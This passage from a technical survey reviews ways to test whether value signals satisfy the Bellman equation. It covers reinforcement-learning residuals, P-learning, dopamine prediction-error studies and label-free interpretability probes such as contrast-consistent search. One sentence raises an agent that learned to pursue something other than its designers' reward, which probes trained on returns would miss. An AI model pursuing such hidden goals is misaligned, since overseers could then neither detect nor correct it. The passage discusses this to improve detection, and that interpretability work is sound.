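A signal can pass these comparisons and still be far from the true values. With γ = 0.99, adding 10 to every value changes the residual by only 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, because the error appears on both sides of the equation and mostly cancels. The residual changes by the full 10 only on the last step, where the next value is fixed at zero. In a 100-step episode whose values are otherwise correct, the average absolute residual is about 0.2. Comparing states further apart makes the error easier to detect. Over 50 steps, the same offset produces a mismatch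 of about 4.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, worked out how loose the connection is. Let Δ(s) be the value error, meaning the candidate value minus the true one. Up to sign, the residual is

Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′)]

Errors in the same direction largely cancel in the residual. A value function that is 1 too high in every state has an average absolute residual of 0.01, while one that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low in each state has an average of about 1, even though its errors are the same size.

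The value error at a state is 1/(1 − γ) times a weighted average of the residuals in the states that the policy goes on to visit. The average value error therefore lies between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ) times the average absolute residual. At γ = 0.99, an average absolute residual of 1 could mean an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

Even these limits fail if the data leave out states that the policy would visit. Suppose every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, and the data contain one step, from s₀ to s₁. The values V(s₀) = 99 and V(s₁) = 100 satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on that step. The data don't constrain V(s₁), so infinitely many wrong value functions fit.

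Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on five simulated robots. The task was to estimate the value of a trained expert's policy. The simulator and the expert were both deterministic, so each TD error equalled the residual and double sampling was unnecessary. One training method minimised the squared residual directly. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fitted the values to targets computed from a frozen earlier copy. The data came either from the expert or from increasingly noisy versions of it. For the humanoid robot, the results were as follows, with value error as a fraction of the average true value:

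| Method | Data | Mean squared residual | Value error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual minimisation | expert | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Residual minimisation | noisiest | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | expert | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | noisiest | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest data, residual minimisation reached a residual thousands of times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation did, but its value error was six times larger. A third method, which fitted the observed returns and ignored the Bellman equation, had the largest residuals on expert data but typically a lower value error than residual minimisation.

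The residual was more informative among value functions trained the same way. On the expert's own data, it correlated strongly with their value error. So comparing checkpoints of one agent with the same readout is safer than ranking different networks.

Zitovsky and colleagues partly defend the residual. They prove that a small residual guarantees accurate values if the data cover every state and action often enough, and they blame earlier failures on biased estimates, narrow data and sets of candidates that were all poor. Their regression method chose good agents on several tasks, including Atari games. But their guarantee is tighter for the accuracy of the values than for the quality of the resulting policy, and it weakens as γ approaches 1.

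If a network can still act in its environment, one can check the signal's accuracy directly by running the policy from many states and comparing the signal with the average return from each. Any report of consistency should include both this comparison and the residual, since a signal can do well on one and badly on the other.

### When the agent's picture of the world is wrong

All these tests use real transitions, which an agent may be wrong about. Suppose an agent in S expects to reach W 70% of the time, but actually reaches it 50% of the time. Its value of 0.7 for S matches its expectations, but the residual on real transitions is −0.2.

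Some agents learn an explicit model of their environment, so researchers can check the agent's values against it. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021) estimated a state's value several times, running the agent's model forward a different number of steps each time and using its value function to estimate the rewards after that. If the model and value function agreed, all the estimates would match. The researchers used the disagreement between estimates as a measure of what the agent hadn't learned, and it helped agents explore and act more safely in changed conditions. A large internal residual may therefore mean that a state is unfamiliar to the agent, even if the agent's value function is good elsewhere.

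Most networks have no separate model to run, but their values may contain one. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the Bellman equation for a deterministic environment with known rewards and discount:

V(s′) = (Q(s,a) − r)/γ

If Q(s,a) is 0.81, the reward is 0 and γ is 0.9, then the next state has value 0.9, and one can identify it by searching for the state with that value. This works only if every state has a different value. When γ is close to 1, the method finds the right state as long as the errors in the values are below about a quarter of the smallest gap between any two states' values. If several states share a value, Adamczyk suggests keeping only nearby ones, or using the value functions of other tasks or policies to narrow the list.

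### P-learning

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, extend the idea to random environments with a method called P-learning. Ordinary Q-learning holds the environment fixed and adjusts the values until they satisfy the Bellman equation. P-learning holds the values fixed and adjusts the transition probabilities P. It works on agents trained for several goals, each with its own known reward. For a goal g, the equation is

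Q_g(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) M_g(s′), where M_g(s′) = r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)

The sum runs over the next states s′. Everything except P is known, and P enters linearly, so each goal supplies one linear equation.

Suppose an action can lead to X, Y or Z. For the first goal, M is 1 at X, 0.5 at Y and 0 at Z, and the agent's Q-value is 0.5. The agent could be certain of reaching Y, or it could expect X and Z with equal probability. For a second goal, M is 1 at Y and 0 at the others, and Q is 0.2. The probability of Y must then be 0.2, and the first goal's Q-value implies that X and Z each have probability 0.4.

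With a finite number of states, P-learning starts from a guess P₀ and repeats the update

P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q)

Here M is the matrix with one row per goal and one column per state, and Q is the list of the agent's values for one state and action. Letcher and colleagues prove that, if the step size α is below 2 divided by the square of M's largest singular value, the process converges to

P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

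M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which gives the best least-squares solution when M has no ordinary inverse. The second term is the part of the initial guess that the Q-values don't constrain. When the columns of M are linearly independent, this term is zero and the solution is unique. If the Q-values are also exact, that solution is the true environment. In larger problems, a neural network represents P. Double sampling then takes almost no extra work, because both next states come from the network being fitted.

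The number of goals needed depends on the environment. In a finite deterministic environment, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. One exception is a maze with a reward only at the exit, where all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value. A finite random environment needs as many goals as states in the general case. If each action can lead to at most N states, N − 1 goals are enough when those states are known, and 2N − 1 when they aren't. Extra policies or discounts can't generally replace extra goals in random environments, which limits Adamczyk's suggestion to deterministic ones. In continuous spaces, the guarantees mostly require goals that cover a whole region.

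The experiments needed fewer goals than the theory guarantees will suffice. In FourRooms, a grid of 68 squares, one goal was enough to recover the deterministic version exactly. Four goals were enough when wind sometimes pushed the agent sideways. With squares that teleported the agent to a random place in another room, planning in a model recovered from 20 goals came within about 0.1% of the best return on new goals.

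Reacher is a simulated two-joint arm, and the agent trained on only four target positions for its fingertip. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal on three new goals, including one that specified the speed of the joints. This is stronger evidence than the low model error, because the extraction network starts from a prediction of no movement, which may be nearly right for a single short step. Across 42 network sizes, agents with higher returns tended to have more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

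In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four positions and another on four velocities. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Both agents may have learned the same slightly inaccurate model of the environment, or the shared error may come from the extraction, which used the same settings for both.

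### The cost of leaving the transitions free

P-learning can hide an inconsistency by fitting transition probabilities to the values. If a signal reads 0.7 at S, 1 at W and 0 at L, the agent may overrate S, or it may expect to reach W 70% of the time, and the three readings can't show which. Letcher and colleagues prove more generally that with as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values, even random numbers, satisfies the Bellman equation exactly for some transition probabilities P. Fitting the transitions freely therefore weakens the test, much as fitting the rewards freely does.

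However, the solution for random numbers may not describe a possible environment, because some entries of P can be negative. For example, a reading of 1.3 at S would require a probability of 1.3 for W and −0.3 for L. Requiring valid probabilities rules this out, but with one goal, any reading at S between those at W and L still passes, including both 0.01 and 0.7. Requiring a deterministic environment is stricter, because the reading at S must then match the reading at either W or L.

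Using more goals than unknowns would make the fit a real test of consistency again. In windy FourRooms, the extraction allowed five possible next squares for each move: the current square and its four neighbours. Four goals and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 provide five equations, just enough to determine the probabilities, so a good fit there is weak evidence of consistency. A fifth goal would add an equation that those probabilities might not satisfy. A researcher could similarly infer the transitions from some goals and compute residuals on the rest. For example, if the agent expects to reach W 70% of the time, its value at S for the goal of reaching L should be 0.3.

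A chess network or a language model trained on one reward usually has only one value signal, so there is no second goal to check. The researcher then has to use real transitions or find out separately what the network predicts will happen next.

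## Prediction errors and value signals in the brain

Neuroscientists first found a signal in the brain that looked like the TD error and then had to infer the values behind it, whereas a researcher who studies an artificial network starts with a candidate value and computes its TD errors. The brain's signal comes from neurons that release dopamine. These neurons are in the midbrain, many of them in the ventral tegmental area, and send much of their output to the striatum, a region involved in learning and in choosing actions. Researchers have since borrowed the name "dopamine" for certain units in language models, which a later section covers.

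### Bursts and dips

*The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* summarises the classic findings from Wolfram Schultz's recordings of single dopamine neurons in animals receiving rewards. At rest, the neurons fire about 4 to 5 times per second, and an unexpected reward produces a burst. Once the animal has learned that a cue precedes the reward, the burst follows the cue and the reward itself produces no increase. If the expected reward doesn't arrive, firing drops below the resting rate.

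Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that this is how a TD error behaves. Suppose the animal waits, then a cue appears, and one step later comes a reward of 1. Nothing tells the animal when the next cue will appear, so the waiting state has a low value, which can be rounded to zero. With γ = 0.9, the TD errors are:

- reward before learning: 1 + 0 − 0 = 1
- cue after learning: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9
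- reward after learning: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0
- omitted reward after learning: 0 + 0 − 1 = −1

The dip is evidence that the neurons don't signal surprise or salience, because a missing reward is also surprising and would cause a burst if they did. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, an early reward causes a burst, while a late one causes a dip at the usual time and a burst when it arrives.

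The Rescorla–Wagner model, an older learning rule, also uses prediction errors, but it treats a whole trial as one event, so it has no error at the cue. Tasks with several rewards further distinguish the theories. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multistep task in which the responses of monkey dopamine neurons closely matched the difference between the sum of several future rewards and the prediction of that sum.

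### Value or its rate of change

When an animal moves towards a reward, dopamine in the striatum often rises over several seconds. This rise could represent value, as some researchers concluded, or a TD error, since both can increase on the way to a reward. For example, if successive positions are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 and γ is 0.9, the TD errors between them are 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2, each 0.8 times the value of the position the animal is leaving. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) reports that dopamine ramped up in proportion to the value of each location as rats ran through a maze, which fits both theories.

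In *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019) used a virtual corridor to separate prediction errors from value signals in mice. Each mouse stood on a wheel with its head fixed and watched the corridor move past at constant speed. It received a drop of water near the end, whether or not it ran. An optical fibre measured the activity of dopamine axons in the ventral striatum. On some trials, the scene jumped forward to a point 70% of the way along the corridor, from either far back or nearby. On others, it froze at that point for five seconds.

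If dopamine represents value, it should step up to the same level after either jump and hold steady during a pause. If it represents TD error, it should spike briefly after a jump, higher after the longer one, and fall to baseline during a pause. The spike was 2.25 times as high as the peak of the ordinary ramp after the long jump and 1.35 times as high after the short jump. During pauses the signal fell to baseline, and it spiked when the scene moved again. The deviations from the value prediction followed the TD pattern in 9 of 11 mice. The pauses are weaker evidence than the jumps, because a value signal should also fall if the mouse thinks the trial has been abandoned.

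Kim and colleagues then changed the speed of the scene. Value should peak at the same level at any speed, but its change per second should peak higher when the scene moves faster. The ramp was higher at double speed and lower at half speed. In another experiment, jumps of equal length produced larger responses closer to the goal, which suggests that value rises more and more steeply along the corridor.

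A jump is also a visual surprise, which could itself have caused the response, so the researchers varied the amount of water. Both the ramp and the response to jumps were larger when the reward was larger, and jumps caused no such response in mice that had not been trained with rewards. Recordings from single neurons, measurements of dopamine release and a task with a bar moving down a screen gave similar results. Across the three manipulations, a TD-error model fitted the data much better than a value model. The two models fitted ordinary runs equally well, so the manipulations were needed to distinguish them.

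After training, an agent with accurate values on a predictable track should have no TD error until the end, because value grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step and discounting cancels the growth. A ramp that persists after training therefore means that the values and discount behind the signal don't satisfy the Bellman equation. Kim and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the animal's position shapes the value curve. Visual landmarks keep that uncertainty low near the goal, whereas an animal that can only track elapsed time becomes less certain as the delay goes on. This could explain why ramps are rare in tasks with a cue followed by an empty delay.

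### The backward shift during learning

TD learning also predicts how the signal should move while the animal is still learning. In the chain from A to B used earlier, suppose that A appears at an unpredictable moment, both values start at zero, and learning adds half of each TD error to the value. The errors on the first four passes are:

| Pass | A appears | A to B | Reward after B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
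| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The largest error moves from the reward to the middle of the delay and then to the cue, because A's value is updated from B's, and B has to acquire a value first. A Monte Carlo learner, which waits for the outcome and then updates every state directly, would reach the same values, but its error would not pass through the middle. The error's passage through the middle is therefore evidence that the brain uses one prediction to train another.

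For years nobody saw the shift in dopamine recordings. Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues looked for it in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (2020), using a longer delay between an odour and a drop of water. In every mouse, the peak of dopamine activity during the delay moved earlier, by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average. The peak moved faster when experienced mice learned that an odour previously followed by nothing now predicted water. Licking can disturb optical recordings, but in these reversal experiments it peaked almost 0.9 seconds later than dopamine and its timing didn't shift consistently.

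Amo and colleagues also explain why others could have missed the effect. The intermediate errors are small. A slow optical sensor makes them easier to see by summing them over time, but it also blurs events that are close together. In experienced mice, a new odour caused an immediate burst, probably because it resembled odours that had predicted water, and this burst partly hid the later peak.

The result doesn't settle how all dopamine responses develop. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* found that the response to a predicted reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the cue took weeks to grow. Some lag is expected, as the table shows, but a simple TD model can't easily explain one that long. Some versions of TD learning don't predict a shift at all, so failure to see one doesn't rule out the theory.

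### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Individual dopamine neurons differ, although the argument so far has treated dopamine as a single signal. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) proposed that these differences are useful. In their account, the brain learns a range of predictions that together describe the distribution of possible rewards, whereas in the standard theory it learns only the average.

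Predictors can learn at different rates from positive and negative errors. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. If a predictor weights positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones, its value V settles where 3 × (1 − V) = V, which is 0.75. With the weights reversed, it settles at 0.25. A population with many different weightings therefore represents the spread of outcomes as well as their mean.

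Recordings of dopamine neurons in mice supported the proposal. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found a similar arrangement in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. Neurons there differed in their value predictions, and each neuron's prediction correlated with how unequally it responded to positive and negative prediction errors.

A standard Bellman test would reject such neurons. Even after learning is complete, the optimistic neuron's average TD error is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Its value satisfies a different equation, which weights positive errors more heavily than negative ones, so a researcher has to know or estimate the weighting before deciding that the value is inconsistent.

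Unequal responses to positive and negative errors can also create a ramp in average firing that exists on no single trial, as Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) showed in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*. A neuron that fires 4 or 5 times per second at rest has much more room to increase its firing than to reduce it. When rewards are uncertain, positive and negative errors keep passing back through the delay before the reward. They should cancel when averaged over trials, but the dips in firing are compressed and the bursts are not, so the average rises towards the time of reward.

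### Neurons with different discounts

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found that dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. Mice smelled one of four odours, which signalled water after a delay of 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while in others the response fell gradually as the delay grew. Across 50 neurons, the fitted discount factor averaged 0.56 per second (standard deviation 0.21), so for a typical neuron a reward lost almost half its value with each second of delay.

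Whole animals, including people, tend to discount hyperbolically, with a steep drop at first and a slower decline later, but the individual neurons fitted an exponential curve better. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) had already shown that many exponential discounters with different rates produce roughly hyperbolic behaviour when combined, so both findings could be true.

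Neurons with different discounts are a problem for a consistency test that assumes one discount. If two neurons have discounts of 0.8 and 0.4 per second and each is consistent, the average of their signals for a reward of 1 is 0.6 one second before the reward, 0.4 at two seconds and 0.288 at three. With γ = 0.6, the average passes the test over the last second before the reward, but the residual is −0.04 at two seconds and −0.048 at three, which is a sixth of the value there. No other single γ works, because the average falls by a third between one and two seconds and by 28% between two and three. An electrode or probe that mixes signals with different discounts can therefore make consistent signals look inconsistent.

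Fitting a separate discount to each neuron avoids this, but it also makes the test easier to pass. To check the fitted discounts, Masset and colleagues recorded 43 of the neurons on the same day in the virtual corridor and estimated each neuron's discount again from the shape of its ramp. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.45. They could also use the discounts from the corridor to work out the expected delay from the neurons' responses to the odours, better than chance for three of the four delays.

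Their analysis of the corridor offers another explanation for the persistent ramps. In continuous time, the TD error of neuron i is

δᵢ = r + dV/dt + ln(γᵢ)V

If all neurons share one value function V, it can satisfy the Bellman equation for at most one discount factor on the steps without reward. Neurons with a higher discount factor than this one then have a positive error that grows towards the goal, and those with a lower one have a negative error that grows in size. Among 90 neurons, the researchers found ramps in both directions, and some that changed direction on the way to the goal. A model in which each neuron contributes to a separate value function gave similar results, so the recordings don't show whether the brain has one value function or many.

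Discounting also varies by location in the brain. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that time horizons in rats become shorter from the ventral to the dorsolateral striatum. In *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals*, a discount factor of 0.66 best explained the activity of one monkey dopamine neuron. Another neuron had a discount factor of 0, so it can't provide evidence of consistency between states.

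### Supplying the value by hand

In all these experiments, the researchers could not observe the value function and had to guess its shape. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a signal they controlled. They used light to drive D1 neurons, a class of striatal neurons, in mice that had learned no task, and measured the dopamine response. If D1 activity serves as the value signal in this circuit, dopamine should follow the TD error of whatever activity pattern the experimenters choose.

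The researchers tried seven patterns, including steady pulses and ramps. Dopamine rose when a steady train of pulses began and dipped when it ended. During the train it settled below baseline, and stronger stimulation pushed it lower. This drop below baseline distinguishes a TD error from a plain rate of change, which would be zero while the input is constant. With a constant value V and no reward, the TD error is γV − V, which is negative for any γ below 1.

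A model with a single TD step predicted dopamine release well on data it had not been fitted to (R² = 0.81). More complicated models did no better than this one, and models without the step did worse. The estimated discount was 0.53 per second, close to the average in Masset and colleagues' odour task. Campbell and colleagues note, however, that another group had obtained about 0.9.

This shows that the circuit can compute a TD error from its input, but not that the input is normally an estimate of future reward. In a second experiment, the researchers paired an odour with stimulation of dopamine axons instead of a reward. D1 neurons gradually came to respond to the odour but did not respond to the dopamine itself, as expected of a prediction. The dopamine response to the odour was only about 5% of the response to unexpected water. When the reward was water, a drug that inhibits this part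 of the striatum increased the dopamine response to predicted rewards and reduced the response to the cue, but did not change the response to unpredicted rewards. These effects are expected if the region supplies part of the prediction.

### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) reject the TD account in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. A TD learner predicts how much reward will follow a cue. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), the animal looks back from a reward and works out which earlier events could have caused it. Dopamine then signals that an event has a meaningful causal association. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the memory of earlier events in this model fades at a rate that depends on the usual interval between rewards, so the same delay can count as short in one environment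 and long in another.

Qian and colleagues designed an experiment for which the two theories make different predictions. Mice first learned that a cue predicts a reward. The experimenters then added extra rewards, which came without warning for one group and after a second cue for the other. The backward-looking measure, the share of rewards preceded by the first cue, is the same for both groups. If 100 rewards followed that cue and 100 extra ones did not, the share falls from 1 to 0.5. But licking and the dopamine response to the first cue fell only in the group that received the extra rewards without warning.

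TD learning can explain this because it treats the response to a cue as the increase in value from the state before it. Unannounced rewards make the waiting period more valuable, so the cue adds less. If a second cue announces the extra rewards, much of their value can attach to that cue instead. The explanation depends on how the animal divides the waiting period into states. Qian and colleagues needed a suitable description of the waiting period to fit the data, though neural networks trained with TD learning developed a similar one without being given it.

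*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as partly the same. Every reward in the second group would then still follow a cue of the familiar kind, so the association would survive under ANCCR too. Each side can therefore explain the result by assuming which states or events the animal treats as the same. Leaving the states free makes a theory harder to refute, as with rewards and transitions in the earlier sections. Measuring independently how the animals group cues would be more informative than another fit.

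Dopamine ramps pose a difficulty for simple versions of TD learning. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* varied the pause between trials in a virtual hallway and found ramps only when the pause was short. With a discount factor of 0.56 per second, a reward ten seconds away keeps only 0.3% of its value, so the next trial should have little effect on the value of a position in the current one. To explain this result, a TD model would need discounts or state descriptions that adapt to the pace of the environment. ANCCR has a dependence on pace built in, but it has not yet replaced the TD account of jumps, speed changes and stimulated D1 neurons.

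Dopamine may also carry prediction errors about more than reward. *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (Seitz, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which animals received a cue after a reward instead of before it. The animals learned associations between the two, and suppressing dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue prevented this learning. The researchers conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal. If so, a TD-like response doesn't show that the predicted quantity is value, because predictions of other events also obey the Bellman equation.

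### Action-value neurons and slow drift

In a second line of research, researchers look for the values themselves, especially the action values Q(s,a) from the first section. In the usual experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward change every few dozen trials. The researchers fit a Q-learning model to the choices to estimate both action values on every trial, then look for neurons whose firing is significantly correlated with exactly one of them. Such studies classified between 10 and 40% of neurons in the striatum as action-value neurons.

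Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, ran the same analysis on neurons that could not have encoded the values. They simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and paired them with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The analysis labelled 42% of them action-value neurons, compared with about 10% expected by chance. It also found action values from the simulated task in 36% of neurons recorded from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of neurons recorded from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

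The cause is slow change in both signals. Standard significance tests assume that trials are independent, but an action value and a firing rate that each rise and fall twice in a session will often correlate by chance, even over nearly 200 trials. Longer sessions don't help, because they lower the correlation needed for significance without removing the drift. For randomly drifting neurons, the false positive rate is expected to rise with session length. A researcher who correlates a network's activations with the score over a long game could make the same mistake.

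One of two remedies Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest is to compare each neuron's activity with action values from other sessions as well as its own. A real action-value neuron should match the values from its own session better. In simulations, this permutation test identified 29% of real action-value neurons, while false positives fell to the chance level. When they applied it to recordings from rat basal ganglia (the brain structures that include the striatum), the share of apparent action-value neurons dropped from 32% to 3.6%.

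The other remedy is to mix the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, mark each combination with a cue, and test the neurons against the true probabilities after the animal has learned them. Since the probabilities no longer change slowly, drift can't be mistaken for them. In simulations, this method found 59% of the real action-value neurons and produced no excess false positives.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, responded by reanalysing their own recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats. Besides using the permutation test, they compared each neuron with simulated sessions and with scrambled versions of its own activity that kept the slow drift but removed any link to behaviour. With these last two kinds of test, they found significant action-value signals in every area except the dorsolateral striatum.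 With the permutation test they found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

They also argue that the permutation test is too strict for their task. The better option switched sides at the start of each block, and blocks were about equally long, so action values in one session tended to resemble or mirror those in another. A real action-value neuron would then also correlate with action values from other sessions. The objection is fair, so the drop to 3.6% in the rat recordings may partly reflect the test's lack of sensitivity. Drift can explain many of the neurons in the older studies, but probably not all.

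### Values or preferences

The second criticism, after slow drift, was that an animal can learn to choose well without estimating the value of anything. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner with a single number W, which sets the probability of choosing option 1. After each trial, W changes to make the option just chosen more likely if it was rewarded and less likely if it wasn't. This learner preferred the better option in every block without computing an expected reward.

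A Q-learning model still fits the learner's choices and assigns it action values. Neurons that encoded only the learner's probability of choice were misclassified as action-value neurons 38% of the time. The probability of choice depends on the difference between the two fitted values, so it correlates with both, but in noisy data often only one correlation is significant.

The sum of the action values can distinguish action-value neurons from preference neurons. If the two values vary equally, a neuron that encodes preference should correlate with the difference Q₁ − Q₂ but not with the sum. A neuron that encodes Q₁ alone should correlate with both. In the randomised experiment, requiring both correlations kept 32% of simulated action-value neurons and 5% of preference neurons.

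Shin and colleagues found many neurons in rats whose activity followed the sum of the options' values. The sum was more strongly represented than the difference in every area they examined, which is hard to explain if the neurons encode only preference. In five of the eight areas, including the ventral striatum, neurons tended to encode the sum or difference rather than the value of a single option. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* reports similar results from more recent recordings, in which some neurons' activity rose with the value of an object only if the monkey was about to choose it.

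Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig went further in 2019. They proposed that habits involve no values at all, because an action becomes habitual through repetition, whether or not it earns a reward. Their model keeps a separate goal-directed system that does evaluate outcomes. In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued more broadly that the brain may never compute values as such, since it could learn policies directly and much of the evidence for value neurons has other explanations.

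Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reject the possible reply that a preference already contains value because it reflects the difference between the options. They argue that, under this reply, the claim that the brain represents action values would have no content. The claim means that the brain computes these values and uses them to choose, and a learner that adjusts W does neither.

Dopamine responses are better evidence for stored values. The learner with the single number W reacts to a reward in the same way whether or not it was expected, so its learning doesn't require a signal that disappears when a reward is predicted and dips when a predicted reward is missing. Those responses require some prediction of reward. The prediction could be a single value for the current state, as in an actor-critic system whose actor stores only preferences. This would also fit the prominence of the sum in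 Shin and colleagues' data. The case against stored values is therefore much stronger for action values than for state values.

Researchers can now create value-related signals in the brain as well as look for them. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to make some striatal neurons track action values. The values again came from a Q-learning model fitted to the animals' choices, so the conclusion depends on how well the analysis rules out drift and preference.

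Even a neuron that clearly encoded action value in a task of this kind would provide little evidence about the Bellman equation. The animal faces the same choice over and over, so the Q-learning model has only one state, and its values are running averages of past rewards that don't depend on the value of a next state. The corridor and maze experiments are more relevant, because value there has to pass from one place to another. In the changing maze, *Dual credit assignment processes* found that values spread step by step along the paths rats had just taken, as in TD learning. Values also changed elsewhere in the maze, which suggests that the rats used an internal model to infer the values of places they had not just visited.

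## Looking for a value signal without labels

Most value probes need labels, just as the search for action-value neurons needed values from a fitted model. Researchers who use returns or a critic's output as labels assume that they already know what the network values. If an agent had learned to pursue something other than its designers' reward, researchers who trained a probe on returns would still be looking for the designers' reward.

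An alternative is to write down relations that a concept must satisfy and search the activations for a signal that satisfies them. Value seems well suited to this because it must satisfy the Bellman equation. In the best-known example of this approach, the concept is truth rather than value.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted to find out which statements a language model represents as true, without using human labels or the model's own answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. They turn each question into a contrast pair, in which x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". They then run the model on both texts and record its activations at the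 last token of each.

The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word itself. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activation of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a linear probe with outputs p(x) between 0 and 1 to minimise, on average over the questions,

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term on the left requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it, so the confidence term on the right requires one of the probabilities to be close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

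CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets. Reading the answer from the models' outputs gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels gave 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. However, the CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the CCS scores use whichever of the two readings was more accurate.

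### Concepts defined by their relations

Kaarel Hänni and five colleagues generalised this idea in *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*. They compare it to Ramsification, a way of giving meaning to a theory's new terms. If a theory consists of statements about "electrons", "electron" refers to whatever makes those statements as true as possible. In a neural network, the candidates are the features the network has learned, which rules out many contrived candidates.

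The researcher lists relations the concept should satisfy, rearranges each so that one side is zero, and adds up the squares of the other sides, with a weight for each relation. Before running the search, the researcher should check whether some more natural quantity would also score well, and if so, add a relation that it violates. Supervised probing fits the same scheme, since each label is one more relation. If a few relations are enough to pick out a concept, it must be very natural for the network, but finding it with thousands of labels is much weaker evidence of this. Each added relation is also an assumption about what the network computes, and if one is wrong, the quantity being searched for may not exist.

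One of their examples is the value that an actor internally assigns to a state. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value f(s) for one player should be the negative of the value f(s′) for the other. This relation doesn't fix the scale, because cubing every value turns 0.5 and −0.5 into 0.125 and −0.125, which still sum to zero. Hänni therefore suggests testing calibration by collecting the states with readings between −0.2 and −0.1 and checking that their average outcome is about −0.15. Cubing would also violate the Bellman equation wherever chance matters. If a state worth 0.5 leads equally often to states worth 1 and 0, cubing changes its value to 0.125 but leaves the average value of its successors at 0.5.

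Another proposal looks for search, in the sense of considering several options and picking the best. If a network does this, it may contain a feature for the value of the current situation and others for the values of the options, related by

v₀ = max(v₁, v₂, …, vₖ)

This relation resembles the Bellman optimality equation without a reward, but applied to the options the agent considers. Researchers don't have to try each action in a simulator, and the relation should hold even if the agent is wrong about where its actions lead. Hänni suggested trying it on an agent trained to play CoinRun, a platform game. Researchers who located the agent's search might then be able to redirect it to a different goal. The relation must be combined with others, though, because any feature satisfies it if all the v's are copies of that feature. At a minimum, the option values must differ from one another,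 and each should correspond to an action.

The framework came with no new experiments. Two members of the team, Hänni and Walter Laurito, later worked with Clément Dumas and Robert Klassert to test the two-player relation.

### Two views of a game of Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle to return a ball and loses the point by missing it. Dumas and colleagues trained PPO agents first against themselves and then against a mixture of themselves and their own earlier versions. For the main experiments they chose the most capable agent whose actor and critic were separate networks. They let two agents play and recorded every moment from both players' viewpoints, which gave them contrast pairs s and s′. Their probe f had to minimise

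L = (f(s) + f(s′))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

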